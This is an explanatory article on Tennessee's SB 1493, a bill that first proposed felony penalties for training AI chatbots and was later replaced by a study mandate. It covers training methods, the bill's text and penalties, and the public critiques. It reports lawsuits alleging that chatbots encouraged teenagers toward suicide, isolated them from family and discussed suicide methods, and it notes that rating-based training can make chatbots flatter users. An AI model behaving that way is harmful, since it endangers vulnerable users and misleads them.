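# Tennessee's SB 1493, the bill to make some chatbot training a felony

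## What SB 1493 was and what led to it

Senator Becky Massey filed Senate Bill 1493 (SB 1493) in the Tennessee General Assembly on December 18, 2025. As filed, the bill would have made it a Class A felony, the highest of the state's five lettered felony classes, to train artificial intelligence to do any of eight things, from encouraging suicide to giving emotional support. The legislature replaced the entire text on April 23, 2026, and the governor signed the new version on May 22, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The resulting act, Public Chapter 1066, creates no crime and directs the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, to study artificial intelligence and report by January 31, 2027.

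Both versions have the same number, so they are easy to confuse. LegiList's *SB 1493*, a page on another tracking site, lists the bill as enacted, but the summary below begins "This bill creates a Class A felony offense" and mentions the study only near the end.

### How developers train a chatbot

The bill as filed made the training itself a crime. Its text did not require a prosecutor to show that a chatbot had harmed anyone, or even that anyone had used it. To judge such a law, readers therefore need some idea of what training is and how much of a chatbot's manner comes from it.

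A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means changing the weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text from books, websites and forums. After every prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts, and the patterns of nearly everything people write to one another, including condolences, love letters and abuse. It has no settled character yet. Given the sentence "I've had an awful week and I have nobody to talk to," it may continue like a novel, or like a forum thread with answers from several strangers, some of them unkind.

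Fine-tuning turns this into a model that answers. The developer collects example conversations, written by paid writers or other models, that pair a user's message with the kind of reply the developer wants. Further training on those examples adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. If the example replies to the sentence about the awful week offer sympathy and ask what happened, the model will tend to do the same, and if they are in the voice of a devoted girlfriend, it will tend to adopt that voice. Developers train models to refuse in the same way, using examples in which the reply turns down a dangerous request.

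Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces several replies to one message, and raters, who may be people or other models, mark the better ones. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second model that scores replies, then adjust the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more frequent. If raters mark down harmful answers, the chatbot refuses more firmly. It also becomes warmer, but it is hard to tell whether the developer intended that. People tend to prefer replies that are kind to them and agree with them, so a developer who asks raters only for the more helpful answer can end up with a chatbot that consoles and flatters, although nobody wrote down either as a goal. In the Denver Gazette's *As parents claim some AI chatbots encourage teen suicide*, Alexis Alltop of the advocacy group Healthier Colorado described agreement and validation as things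 companies design into chatbots. That may be right for some products, but the same behavior can also result from the ratings without anyone choosing it.

The last layer involves no training. A company writes instructions, known as a system prompt, which its software places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The instructions can give the chatbot a name, a life story, a tone of voice, a list of subjects to avoid and the number of a crisis line to offer. They do not change the model's weights, and deleting them removes the persona they created. A company could therefore turn a general-purpose model into a companion without training anything, although a persona can also come from fine-tuning. Warmth and refusals come mainly from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but instructions can strengthen or weaken both. Many companies also add separate filters that block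 a message or interrupt a conversation.

One company does not necessarily do all of this. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, pointed out that customers might fine-tune or prompt the same base model for customer service, creative writing, mental health support or companionship. That makes it hard to say at what point in the chain anyone "knowingly" trained the model for a forbidden purpose. Even a developer who controls every stage cannot fully predict the outcome. TACIR's staff wrote in the *Research Plan* (2026) for its study that developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond to a given message, and that safeguards have failed both on their own and when users deliberately got around them.

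### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two lawsuits by bereaved parents came up repeatedly in the debates that led state legislatures to take up chatbots in 2025. Neither case had gone to trial when Massey filed the bill, so the parents' accounts of what the chatbots did were allegations.

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he took his own life in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its cofounders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google for negligence. Futurism reported that Google had given Character.AI significant infrastructure and money. Garcia said she learned only after her son's death that he had exchanged sexually explicit messages with one of the chatbots and had told it about suicidal thoughts. According to the lawsuit, as recounted by the Denver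 Gazette, the chatbot's last messages included a plea to "come home to me as soon as possible", and when he asked what would happen if he came home right then, it urged him to do so, shortly before he died.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son Adam's use of ChatGPT, the company's general-purpose chatbot. According to ArcaMax's summary of their account, he began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to rely on it for emotional support and for advice about his suicidal thoughts. According to *Ohio lawmakers want AI companies held liable for bot encouraged suicides*, a news report on the Ohio House's website, the parents alleged that ChatGPT became their son's "closest confidant" and drew him away from the people around him. They also alleged that it discussed methods of suicide with him, offered to write a suicide letter, and discouraged him from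 telling his family about his state of mind.

Character.AI sold conversation with a character, so a law limited to companion chatbots would cover it. Such a law might not cover ChatGPT, which, according to the Raines, started as a homework tool and became a confidant through use. Legislators who wanted to cover both had to regulate chatbot behavior rather than a type of product. A rule against emotional support itself covers both, but it also covers a great deal else.

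Garcia supported California's SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, at a press conference that StateScoop covered in July 2025 and in testimony to the state assembly. In the transcript *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*, she says that the Google and Apple app stores had both listed the chatbot as safe for children 12 and over, and that her son might be alive if the law had required suicide protocols. In September 2025 she told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" and had designed chatbots to blur the line between human and machine. This accusation of intent is closer to a criminal statute than her lawsuit is, since negligence requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care.

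People outside California shared her worry. The day after Massey filed her bill, WLRN's *Florida legislator proposes bill to place 'common-sense guardrails' for AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Florida state Representative Christine Hunschofsky had proposed a bill of her own, citing the "deep emotional bonds" that young people form with chatbots. In Tennessee, Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, testified to the state's AI Advisory Council on November 17, 2025, a month before Massey's filing. According to PPC Land, he brought transcripts and said that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, escalated his paranoia and discouraged him from seeking human help. He was describing harm to an adult, while the two lawsuits concerned teenagers.

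Cases like these cannot show how common such harm is, but the kind of use they involve is no longer rare. TACIR cites a study by the research organization RAND in which about one in eight teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice.

### The sponsors

Becky Massey, a Republican from Knoxville, ran the Sertoma Center for 25 years. The center provides housing, employment and training for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. According to her campaign site, in her time it had over 200 employees and a $9 million budget, and served more than 100 adults. She won her state Senate seat in a special election in November 2011, chairs the Transportation and Safety Committee and sits on the Health and Welfare Committee. In a 2020 survey, which Ballotpedia's *Becky Duncan Massey* reproduces, she said she cared most about "policies that affect vulnerable people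 and preventative health" and that her work for people with disabilities had led her to the legislature. She also recalled passing a law to decriminalize a low-THC cannabis extract after hearing from the parents of children with severe seizures.

Mary Littleton, a Republican from Dickson, filed the House version, HB 1455, on December 11, 2025, a week before Massey's filing, according to Open States' *HB 1455*. She has chaired the House subcommittee on children and family affairs since 2019. One of her early laws allowed courts to end the parental rights of people convicted of sex trafficking their own child, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Rep. Mary Littleton to retire after 14 years of dedicated public service* (2025). In 2018 she led the effort to widen second-degree murder to cover deaths from illegally distributed fentanyl. That law is a rough precedent for HB 1455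 because it holds a supplier criminally responsible for what a product does to the person who takes it, although it requires a death and HB 1455 required no injury. Littleton had announced her retirement in October 2025, citing her health, so the 2026 session was her last.

Neither sponsor seems to have published an explanation of the bill. NewsNation's *Tennessee bill targets AI trained to hurt, manipulate people*, a report from the Nashville station WKRN before the session opened, linked the proposal to reports of chatbots persuading people, mainly children, to harm themselves or commit crimes. The supporter it quoted, an outside cybersecurity expert named Christopher Warner, talked mostly about criminals using AI to win a victim's trust, which is a different problem from a chatbot befriending a lonely teenager.

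Other Tennessee legislators were more explicit about their motives. When Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary introduced a separate bill requiring child safety plans from large AI companies, officials cited the Raine and Garcia lawsuits as the reason, the Memphis Flyer reported. PRIA's *Tennessee SB 1493* also lists Yager as a cosponsor of SB 1493. This might suggest a shared motive, but it is weak evidence that he supported the original text, because FastDemocracy's list of actions shows Senate sponsors being added only once, on April 20, 2026, three days before the Senate dropped the felony. The House cosponsor was a Democrat, Karen Camper, according to PRIA's *Tennessee HB 1455*.

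The origin of the eight prohibitions is also unclear. In early 2026 a Kansas Senate committee heard a bill that also had eight, including one on emotional support "through open-ended conversations", and three exemptions much like Tennessee's for video games, business uses and voice-operated speakers. Kansas Reflector's *Bill targets emotional, sometimes dangerous interactions between Kansans and artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Kris Kobach, defending the bill by saying that chatbots had encouraged teen suicide. The overlap is too close to be chance. Kansas may have borrowed from Tennessee, or both may have worked from a common draft. Kobach's argument is the closest thing to a public defense of the list by an official promoting it, though the Kansas bill relied on consumer protection law instead of the prison terms in Tennessee's.

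### How a bill moves through the Tennessee legislature

SB 1493 and HB 1455 were identical companion bills. In Tennessee, a senator and a representative normally file the same bill under different numbers, and they may do so before the session begins. The state constitution requires each chamber to pass a bill on three different days. MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for cities, describes the first two rounds as routine, with members passing bills in batches. SB 1493 passed those rounds in the Senate on January 13 and 14, 2026, so neither vote implied that senators approved of it.

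After the second consideration, the speaker refers the bill to a standing committee, which for SB 1493 was Senate Judiciary. The committee can amend it, recommend it or let it die. A favorable committee vote advances the bill, but the full chamber decides whether to pass it on the third consideration.

Lawmakers also receive a cost estimate, called a fiscal note, for bills that affect public spending. Under the statute as printed in Justia's *2018 Tennessee Code* (2018), the legislature's Fiscal Review Committee must supply the note once a committee schedules the bill, and it has 24 hours to prepare one for an amendment if the sponsor asks. The state's main expense from a new felony is usually imprisonment, so an amendment that removes the felony also removes that expense.

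The most important rule here is that no amendment may go beyond a bill's caption, the short statement at its head that names the parts of the state code it may change and its subject. Within the caption, legislators may change anything, including every word of the text. The Sycamore Institute's *6 things to know about legislative session in Tennessee* (2026) gives an example of a narrow caption, which would limit amendments to a single part of the election code and to absentee voting by military personnel. The chief clerks of the two chambers decide whether an amendment fits. Some sponsors write broad captions to leave room for later changes, and TAUD's *Legislative Express* (2026), a newsletter for the state's utility districts, warned in March 2026 that members could rewrite such "caption bills" at any time, often with little notice.

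SB 1493's broad caption covered four titles of the code, on civil remedies, mental health, criminal offenses and commercial transactions, "relative to artificial intelligence". The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), in the form Massey filed, added new sections only to the criminal title, so the caption left room for a quite different law about AI. Both chambers had to pass the same version. If the House amended a Senate bill, the Senate had to vote again to accept the change before the bill could go to the governor.

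## What the bill as filed would have prohibited

As filed, the five-page bill would have added a new part to the criminal title of the Tennessee code. Its central sentence would have made it an offense for a person to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. The bill defines "person", "artificial intelligence" and "train", while "knowingly" has the meaning given in the general criminal code.

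### Who and what the definitions covered

The bill defined "person" as an individual, a for-profit or nonprofit corporation, or another business entity. The definition had no threshold of size, revenue or number of users, so it covered both Google and a student who fine-tuned a model at home.

The bill defined "artificial intelligence" in two parts. The first covered machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. Such a system also had to be able to take input from machines and humans, build models from that input automatically, and use those models to work out options. Many systems besides chatbots fit this description, including spam filters and route planners. The second part added that the term "includes an artificial intelligence chatbot".

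The bill defined a chatbot as AI with a natural language interface and "adaptive, human-like responses" that was capable of meeting a user's social needs. The definition mentioned humanlike features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. It depended on what a system could do, regardless of the purpose its maker sold it for. An AI office assistant that remembers last week's conversation and asks how the user's presentation went might qualify.

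The bill defined "train" as using data and other information to teach an AI system to perceive, interpret and learn from data, so that it could later make decisions based on input from people or machines. This definition is broad enough to cover pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether it covers system prompts. A prompt is arguably "other information", but writing one is not training in the ordinary sense, so the felony might not have applied to companion chatbots built entirely through written instructions.

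The definition also extended to developing a large language model when the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I." Read literally, this covers one model teaching another, a common practice in which developers use a strong model to write example conversations for a weaker one or to score its replies. The drafters may have meant that whoever makes the language model inside a chatbot counts as having trained the chatbot, but the wording fits that reading poorly, because putting a model inside a product is not using it to teach the product. PPC Land nevertheless thought the clause could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta if another company turned one of their models into a companion.

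### The eight acts

The bill as filed made it a felony to train artificial intelligence to:

1. encourage or otherwise support suicide;
2. encourage or otherwise support criminal homicide;
3. provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations;
4. develop an emotional relationship with someone, or otherwise act as a companion;
5. act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional, or give information as if it were one;
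6. otherwise act as a sentient human, or mirror human interactions so that a person would feel able to form a friendship or other relationship with it;
7. encourage someone to withdraw from family, friends or caregivers, or to give the AI financial account details or other sensitive information;
8. simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or other mannerisms.

The items on suicide, homicide, isolation and financial data concern harm, or at least conduct that often leads to it. Few people would defend a chatbot trained to talk someone into suicide. But the prohibition on asking for data did not require fraud, so it also covered ordinary requests. A bank's chatbot that asks for an account number to find a missing payment is encouraging the customer to provide financial account information. The bill also did not define "sensitive information", which tax assistants and symptom checkers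 need in order to work. The isolation clause made no exception for good advice, though a chatbot trained on domestic violence guidance may advise a user to get away from a violent relative.

The other five items concern how a chatbot talks, what it sounds like, and how a user comes to feel about it. The text banned emotional support whether or not it did any good. It did not define the user who "would feel" that a friendship was possible, so it was unclear whether a jury should imagine an average adult or an unusually lonely one. The ban on posing as a clinician is the closest to ordinary law, which also bars people from practicing medicine without a license. But any confident, detailed answer about a drug dose might count as giving information "as if" the AI were a professional. The ban on simulating a human being had no qualifications, so it would have covered an animated receptionist or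 a chatbot that plays a patient for nursing students.

None of the eight items depended on the user's age or on whether the user knew the chatbot was a machine. None mentioned sexual content, although sexually explicit messages were part of Megan Garcia's account of what happened to her son. The bill defined "sexually explicit content" but used the phrase only in the exemption for video games.

The prohibitions also conflicted with one another. A developer that wants to keep its model from encouraging suicide will normally train it on examples in which a user mentions suicide and the reply expresses concern, asks whether the person is safe and offers a crisis line. Such replies provide emotional support, which the bill would have prohibited developers from training a model to do. Because the text had no exception for crisis response, a developer would have faced more legal risk for training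 a model to respond with care than for training it to give a telephone number and end the conversation.

### Why the exemptions may have protected nobody

The bill as filed had three exemptions that seemed to cover ordinary products. The first was for bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. The second was for video-game characters that could talk only about the game and could not discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content. The third was for stand-alone smart speakers, provided that the device did not sustain a relationship over several interactions or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

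The bill's exceptions were all in its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot", but the offense did not mention chatbots. It covered training "artificial intelligence", a broader term that included them. A bot that only answers questions about parcels, for example, would not have counted as a chatbot, but it would still have counted as artificial intelligence because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions toward objectives set by people. Training it to do any of the eight prohibited things would still have been a felony.

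There is a respectable argument that the exempted chatbots fall outside the bill. Courts presume that a legislature meant each clause to have some effect, and on the literal reading the three exemptions have none. The general definition also requires a system that can "perceive real and virtual environments", and a program that receives typed sentences arguably can't. In that case, the bill covers chatbots only because it names them, and the exemptions have an effect. That would also explain why the drafters mentioned chatbots in the definition, which the attorney Elena Gurevich, quoted by PPC Land, found strange. A defendant could add that fair warning is one of the stated objectives of Tennessee's criminal code, as the TBA Law Blog notes, and that someone who read the customer-service exemption would not expect to go to prison for building a customer-service bot.

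A judge might well prefer this argument, but the general definition describes AI as using "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive, and a typed message is an input from a human. A company that relied on the argument would have risked prison for its employees if a court rejected it. One line stating that the offense did not apply to the exempt products would have settled the question.

The exemptions were narrow even if given full effect. PPC Land pointed out that a service bot that also recommends products or remembers customers between visits might no longer be "used only for" customer service. A game character who will talk about grief if the player asks could lose its exemption for discussing mental health, and a smart speaker that tells a good joke could lose its exemption for producing an emotional response. The voice assistant on a phone would not qualify as a stand-alone speaker.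 SB 1493 also had no medical exemption, even for a hospital that trained a chatbot to reassure patients before surgery. The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 1700* (2026), another chatbot bill from the same session, excluded chatbots used in clinical settings under a licensed professional's direct supervision.

### What "knowingly" required

Under the provision reproduced in Law of Self Defense's *Burden of proof*, a prosecutor has to prove both the conduct and the mental state beyond a reasonable doubt. The mental state must also match each element of the offense, according to Counsel Stack's *Requirement of culpable mental state* (2026). A prosecutor would therefore have had to show that a developer knew, in some sense, that it was training a model to do one of the forbidden things, not just that it was training a model.

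Tennessee defines "knowingly" differently for conduct and for results. Under the statute, as given in FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-11-302* (2024), people act knowingly with respect to their conduct when they are aware of its nature. For a result, they must be aware that their conduct is "reasonably certain" to cause it. Which definition applies can decide a case. A second-degree murder opinion from the Tennessee Courts applies the definition for results, so the killer must have been aware that death was reasonably certain. In a child abuse case summarized in Lexplug's *State v. Ducker*, the state supreme court applied "knowing" to the defendant's treatment of the children and did not require awareness that injury would follow.

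Either approach could fit SB 1493. If the crime was a type of conduct, the state would have had to show that the developer understood what kind of training it was doing, for example that the sample replies were meant to console. If a chatbot's later behavior counted as a result, the state would have had to show that the developer was aware this behavior was reasonably certain to follow. The word "to" in "train artificial intelligence to" suggests a purpose. But the bill did not use the word "intentionally", which in Tennessee means that the behavior was the person's conscious objective. A company that rewards the replies users like best, and is aware that this makes its model affectionate, could act knowingly even if affection was never the goal.

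Awareness of a risk would not have been enough on either approach. Someone who is aware of a substantial risk and disregards it is reckless, which is a lower mental state than the bill required. The difference would have mattered a good deal in cases like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Developers generally train their models to refuse to encourage suicide, but the training sometimes fails. Proof that a company knew of such failures and released the model anyway would suggest recklessness. Proof that it knowingly trained the model to encourage suicide would be far harder to find. Knowledge would be easier to prove for emotional support, because companies often decide deliberately how a model should answer a distressed user and record the decision. The mental state requirement would therefore have given developers the most protection against the most serious charges on the list and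 the least against the charge of training a model to provide emotional support.

That protection would have been weaker for a company that repeated its training after a warning. If complaints had shown the company that training on its ratings produced a possessive companion, and it then trained the next version on the same ratings, it could hardly claim that it didn't expect the same result.

### Prison terms and fines

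The bill as filed made all eight acts Class A felonies, including the milder ones. A Class A felony carries 15 to 60 years in prison, and the code still sets those limits, according to Counsel Stack's *Authorized terms of imprisonment and fines for felonies and misdemeanors* (2026). Within those limits, the sentence depends mainly on the defendant's record. The Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference's *Sentencing Matrix* (2025), a table for prosecutors, lists the sentencing ranges and when a prisoner first becomes eligible for release.

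| Range for a Class A felony | Earlier convictions | Prison term | Eligible for release after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | None | 13.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Range I | None, or too few for Range II | 15 to 25 years | 4.5 to 7.5 years |
| Range II | Two to four of Class A, B or C, or one of Class A | 25 to 40 years | 8.8 to 14 years |
| Range III | Five or more of Class A, B or C, or two of Class A | 40 to 60 years | 18 to 27 years |
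| Career | Three of Class A, or a longer record of serious felonies | 60 years | 36 years |

An engineer with a clean record would have been sentenced in Range I, the source of the 15 to 25 years cited in many accounts of the bill. A judge who found mitigating circumstances could have reduced the sentence to as little as 13.5 years. Prisoners in Range I normally become eligible for release after serving 30 percent of their sentence, though release is not guaranteed. Tennessee requires 85 or 100 percent for certain named crimes. The bill as filed did not amend the sentencing title to add its offense to those crimes, so the 30 percent rule would presumably have applied.

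A jury may also fine an individual up to $50,000 for a Class A felony. For a corporation the maximum is $350,000, according to LegalFix's *Authorized terms of imprisonment and fines for felonies and misdemeanors* (2019), which is a small sum for a large AI developer. A corporation cannot go to prison, so the severe part of the penalty would have fallen on people, and the text made it hard to tell which people. The engineer who starts the training run, the writer who composes the sample replies, the contractor who rates them and the executive who approves the plan could all be said to have trained the model.

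*Tennessee bill turns building a chatbot into a Class A felony*, schwit1's submission to the technology forum Slashdot, wrongly describes Class A as "the same category as first-degree murder". Tennessee law places first-degree murder one class above Class A (Justia, *Classification of first degree murder*, 2017). First-degree murder is punishable by death, life without parole or life imprisonment (Justia, *First degree murder*, 2024), none of which is available for a Class A felony as such.

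The mistake is understandable, because courts treat first-degree murder as a Class A offense when they count a defendant's earlier convictions. A table for crimes committed before November 1989, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, also puts it in Class A. The accurate comparison is with second-degree murder, a knowing killing, which FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-13-210* (2024) lists as a Class A felony, or with attempted first-degree murder. Even then, only the length of the sentence is similar. People convicted of second-degree murder for killings since July 2022 must serve their whole sentence, while a developer in Range I could have asked for parole after serving less than a third.

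### The civil suit

An individual "aggrieved by a violation" could also have sued the violator, with or without a criminal conviction. The bill did not define "aggrieved" or limit the word to users. If the injured person was under 18, incompetent, incapacitated or dead, a guardian, a representative of the estate, another family member or someone appointed by the court could have taken over the claim. Parents like Megan Garcia or the Raines could therefore have sued, but they would have had to prove that the company knowingly trained its chatbot for a forbidden purpose.

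Plaintiffs could have chosen between their actual damages, including damages for emotional distress, and liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum that does not depend on proof of loss. This would have made small grievances worth suing over, especially because successful plaintiffs could also have recovered attorney's fees. A user who felt misled by an affectionate chatbot but had no measurable loss could have sought the same $150,000 as someone who had been hospitalized.

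A plaintiff could also have sought punitive damages under the state's general statute. According to LegalFix's *Punitive damages* (2019), that statute requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted maliciously, intentionally, fraudulently or recklessly, and it caps the award at $500,000 or twice the compensatory damages, whichever is greater. Since twice the fixed sum of $150,000 is $300,000, a plaintiff who took that sum could have received at most $500,000 in punitive damages and $650,000 altogether, before fees. State judges do enforce the cap, and in a fraud case published by the Tennessee Courts, an appeals court cut an award from $600,000 to $500,000. Federal courts disregard the cap, according to Tavrn, a company that sells software to law firms, and an AI developer based in another state could easily have ended up in federal court.

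The limit on punitive damages does not apply when the act that injured the plaintiff also led to the defendant's felony conviction. Because every violation of the bill as filed was a felony, a single conviction could have removed the limit for everyone injured by the same act of training. For a large company, that would have been a much greater threat than the $350,000 fine.

Besides awarding money, a court could have ordered the defendant to stop operating the AI until it had corrected the violation, temporarily at first and permanently after judgment. It could also have ordered the defendant to retrain the AI to comply with the law. One user's lawsuit could therefore have put a whole service at risk. Retraining can also change more than the behavior it targets. New examples and ratings can make a model less affectionate, but they may also make it worse at comforting a frightened user in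 an emergency or writing a convincing love letter for a novel.

### Four products under the text

The bill would have punished training done on or after July 1, 2026. A company could have kept offering a model it finished in June, but would have faced legal risk once it trained an update. The examples below therefore assume training after that date.

A developer that fine-tuned a general assistant's voice mode on recordings of actors, so that it laughed, hesitated and lowered its voice at sad news, would have knowingly trained it to reproduce a human voice and human mannerisms. The last of the eight prohibitions named both. Having the assistant announce that it was a machine would not have helped, because the clause did not require deception. The developer's best defense would have been to argue that simulating a human being means passing for one. A court could have accepted that, though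 nothing else in the clause supports it, and critics in the National Law Review thought the clause covered mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot. If the developer had also trained the assistant to respond kindly to distress, it would have faced a second charge, for emotional support. None of the exemptions fits a product that people use for many purposes, from spreadsheets to personal troubles.

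A retailer's customer service bot looks safer. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a licensed model on old customer chats, and the bot tracks parcels, apologizes for delays and takes card numbers for refunds. If the exemptions worked, a bot that did only this would be outside the definition of a chatbot, and probably outside the bill. If they did not, the main problem would be the card numbers, since the retailer has trained the bot to ask for financial account information. Its friendly manner would be a lesser worry, because few customers would expect to form a friendship with it. A prosecutor might never bring such a case, but a customer seeking $150,000 would have more reason to sue. The retailer could reduce its own risk by writing a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, so that any question about training would concern the supplier.

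The clearest violation of the four would have been a companion app for adults. Suppose the company checks ages, states on every screen that the companion is an AI, and fine-tunes its model to remember birthdays and say it misses the user. It has trained the model to develop an emotional relationship and act as a companion, which is almost the wording of the bill, and its own advertising would prove that it did so knowingly. The disclosure might help against a charge of training the model to act as a sentient human, but disclosure, age and consent are all irrelevant to the companionship charge. A satisfied subscriber is not obviously "aggrieved" and might never sue, but the felony did not depend on anyone's complaint. A competitor that sold the same experience through a system prompt, on a model it had not trained, would have had a serious argument that the offense did not cover it.

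Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a developer might publish a general-purpose model that a stranger then fine-tunes into a companion. The stranger has plainly trained it for a forbidden purpose, but the developer probably has not if it knows only that someone will do this. Read literally, the clause on language models adds little, because the stranger altered the developer's model and did not use it to teach another. If a court took the clause to cover any model that ends up inside a companion, the case would depend on whether a general awareness of what people do with open models counts as knowledge. The developer would be at greater risk if it had itself made the published version warm and consoling.

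Tennessee also punishes people who help with a felony. Under the law as printed in Counsel Stack's *Criminal responsibility for facilitation of felony* (2026), a person is liable if they know that someone else intends to commit a specific felony and knowingly give substantial assistance. Publishing weights for unknown downloaders does not fit that description, but answering the stranger's email about how to make the companion more devoted might very well fit it. Facilitation ranks one class below the crime itself, as Justia's *Criminal Responsibility for Facilitation of Felony* (2021) shows, so the helper would have faced a Class B felony, with 8 to 12 years for a first-range offender according to Casemine's *Sentence ranges*. An injunction would have achieved little by that stage, because a court could order the stranger to shut the companion down but could not recall the copies others had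 already downloaded.

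## The dispute over the bill, December 2025 to February 2026

The public argument over the bill began online the day Massey filed it, weeks before the legislature met. The first critics were a lawyer, a policy analyst and an investor, and PPC Land collected their posts.

### First reactions

In a LinkedIn post on December 18, 2025, Elena Gurevich, an attorney who works on AI and intellectual property, questioned the bill's definition of "train", particularly the clause that counted some development of language models as training. She compared the ban on "knowingly training models" to trying "to hold water with a sieve". She seems to have meant that a model learns its behavior from so many sources that forbidding a few kinds of behavior will not prevent them. Better definitions would not answer that objection, because it applies to the whole idea of the bill.

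Dean W. Ball, whom PPC Land describes as an AI governance expert, posted on X on December 26 about the bill's prison term of 15 to 25 years for training a model to "provide emotional support through open-ended conversations with a user". The term was correct for a first offender, but the quotation left out a word, which made the bill sound narrower than it was. The Tennessee General Assembly's text prohibited training a model to provide emotional support "including" through open-ended conversations, so it also covered training a chatbot to give one scripted line of comfort.

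Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, responded the next day. He called the bill "a case study in the idiocy that will destroy AI innovation in America" and a reason to support preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. He wrote that big technology companies could afford "the army of lawyers" but startups could not.

Tan's argument about cost applies to laws that require audits and reports, which cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue. SB 1493 required neither, but it would have exposed whoever trained a model to prosecution. A startup that rents a model from a large developer and gives it a personality through a system prompt could plausibly have argued that it had not trained the model, a defense the large developer lacked. A startup that fine-tuned its own companion would have been in a much worse position. In a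 company of ten people, a prosecutor could easily have identified who decided how the model should talk.

Tan treated the bill as a reason to preempt state laws, but Ball thought the industry would first have to accept real federal safeguards. Ball told Tan that anyone who wanted preemption should "happily make serious concessions" to get it, such as "something that looks like the Blackburn proposal". Marsha Blackburn is a Republican U.S. senator from Tennessee. Ball complained that Tan's side had instead made last-minute attempts to push preemption through in exchange for "basically no guardrails".

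It is not clear which text Ball had in mind. Blackburn released a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, only in March 2026, according to her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg of what appears to be that draft, gives some idea of the concessions involved. It describes a duty of care for chatbots and fines of up to $100,000 per offense when a chatbot encourages self-harm or solicits minors for sexually explicit conduct. A company could comply with these provisions, which concern harm to users, and still sell a friendly chatbot.

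### Oliver Roberts's case against the bill

On February 11, 2026, the National Law Review published a much fuller criticism, *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots*. WashU Law's *About Oliver Roberts* lists the article among his publications. Roberts co-directs the law school's AI program, founded an AI company called Wickard, and edits the National Law Review's publication on AI and the law. He had already criticized a Texas AI bill as overbroad and the European Union's AI Act as burdensome.

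He called the prohibitions on encouraging suicide and homicide uncontroversial, and he acknowledged at least six lawsuits over minors whom chatbots had allegedly encouraged to harm themselves. But he objected that the bill also forbade what nearly every major chatbot does. He argued that anyone who has used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude knows that their makers design them to simulate human conversation. "It is the product," he wrote. Voice modes had been standard for more than two years, with millions of daily users. A felony of simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms" would therefore apply to ordinary products whose makers openly describe them as machines.

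Roberts also considered the clauses on companionship and emotional support subjective and overbroad, since developers design modern models to seem empathetic. To show that AI companions were mainstream, he cited surveys in which about 72 percent of teenagers had used them. He argued that developers could not train a model to converse while leaving out companionship, and that because they release the same models across the country, a felony law in one state could lead them to withdraw products everywhere or "lobotomize" them for everyone. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the states, and he offered SB 1493 as an example of how not to regulate. He preferred laws aimed at demonstrable harm or at disclosure, like those in California and New York.

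He was plainly right about voice modes, because disclosure was no defense under the clause. His argument is weaker for a text assistant that answers in numbered steps and reminds users that it is software. Such an assistant simulates human conversation, but it less obviously simulates a human being.

Roberts also misread the text when he wrote that the clause "treats the deployment of voice-based AI chatbots as criminal conduct" and that companies would have to halt deployment. The bill would have criminalized only training. A hospital would not have committed the offense by installing a finished voice assistant in its waiting room, and a court could have ordered a company to stop operating an AI only in a civil lawsuit.

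Roberts also overstated the risk when he wrote that developers could face prosecution "merely for training AI models capable of ordinary chat". The bill applied to what a developer had knowingly trained a model to do, so a model's capability alone would not have been enough. Roberts quoted the word "knowingly" but did not discuss what a prosecutor would have had to prove. He also did not mention the three exemptions, though they were so poorly worded that the omission may have made little difference.

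The confusion between training and deployment continued after his article. In April 2026 the anonymous Reddit user HumanSkyBird urged anyone who deployed a commercial AI service to read the bill immediately. Staff at TACIR, the commission that later received the study, also described the felony loosely, writing that the bill would have covered training an AI "in such a way as might cause one of several harms" (TACIR, 2026). This description makes the felony sound both broader and milder than it was. A chance of harm was not enough for the offense, and several of the eight acts, such as giving emotional support, need not be harmful.

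Roberts made his own preference clearer when he criticized a New York bill in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*. He proposed a narrow law against chatbots that falsely claim to hold a license or falsely say that a human professional has reviewed their answers. A similar law in Tennessee would have kept the core of the clause on posing as a clinician and dropped the clauses on friendship and manner.

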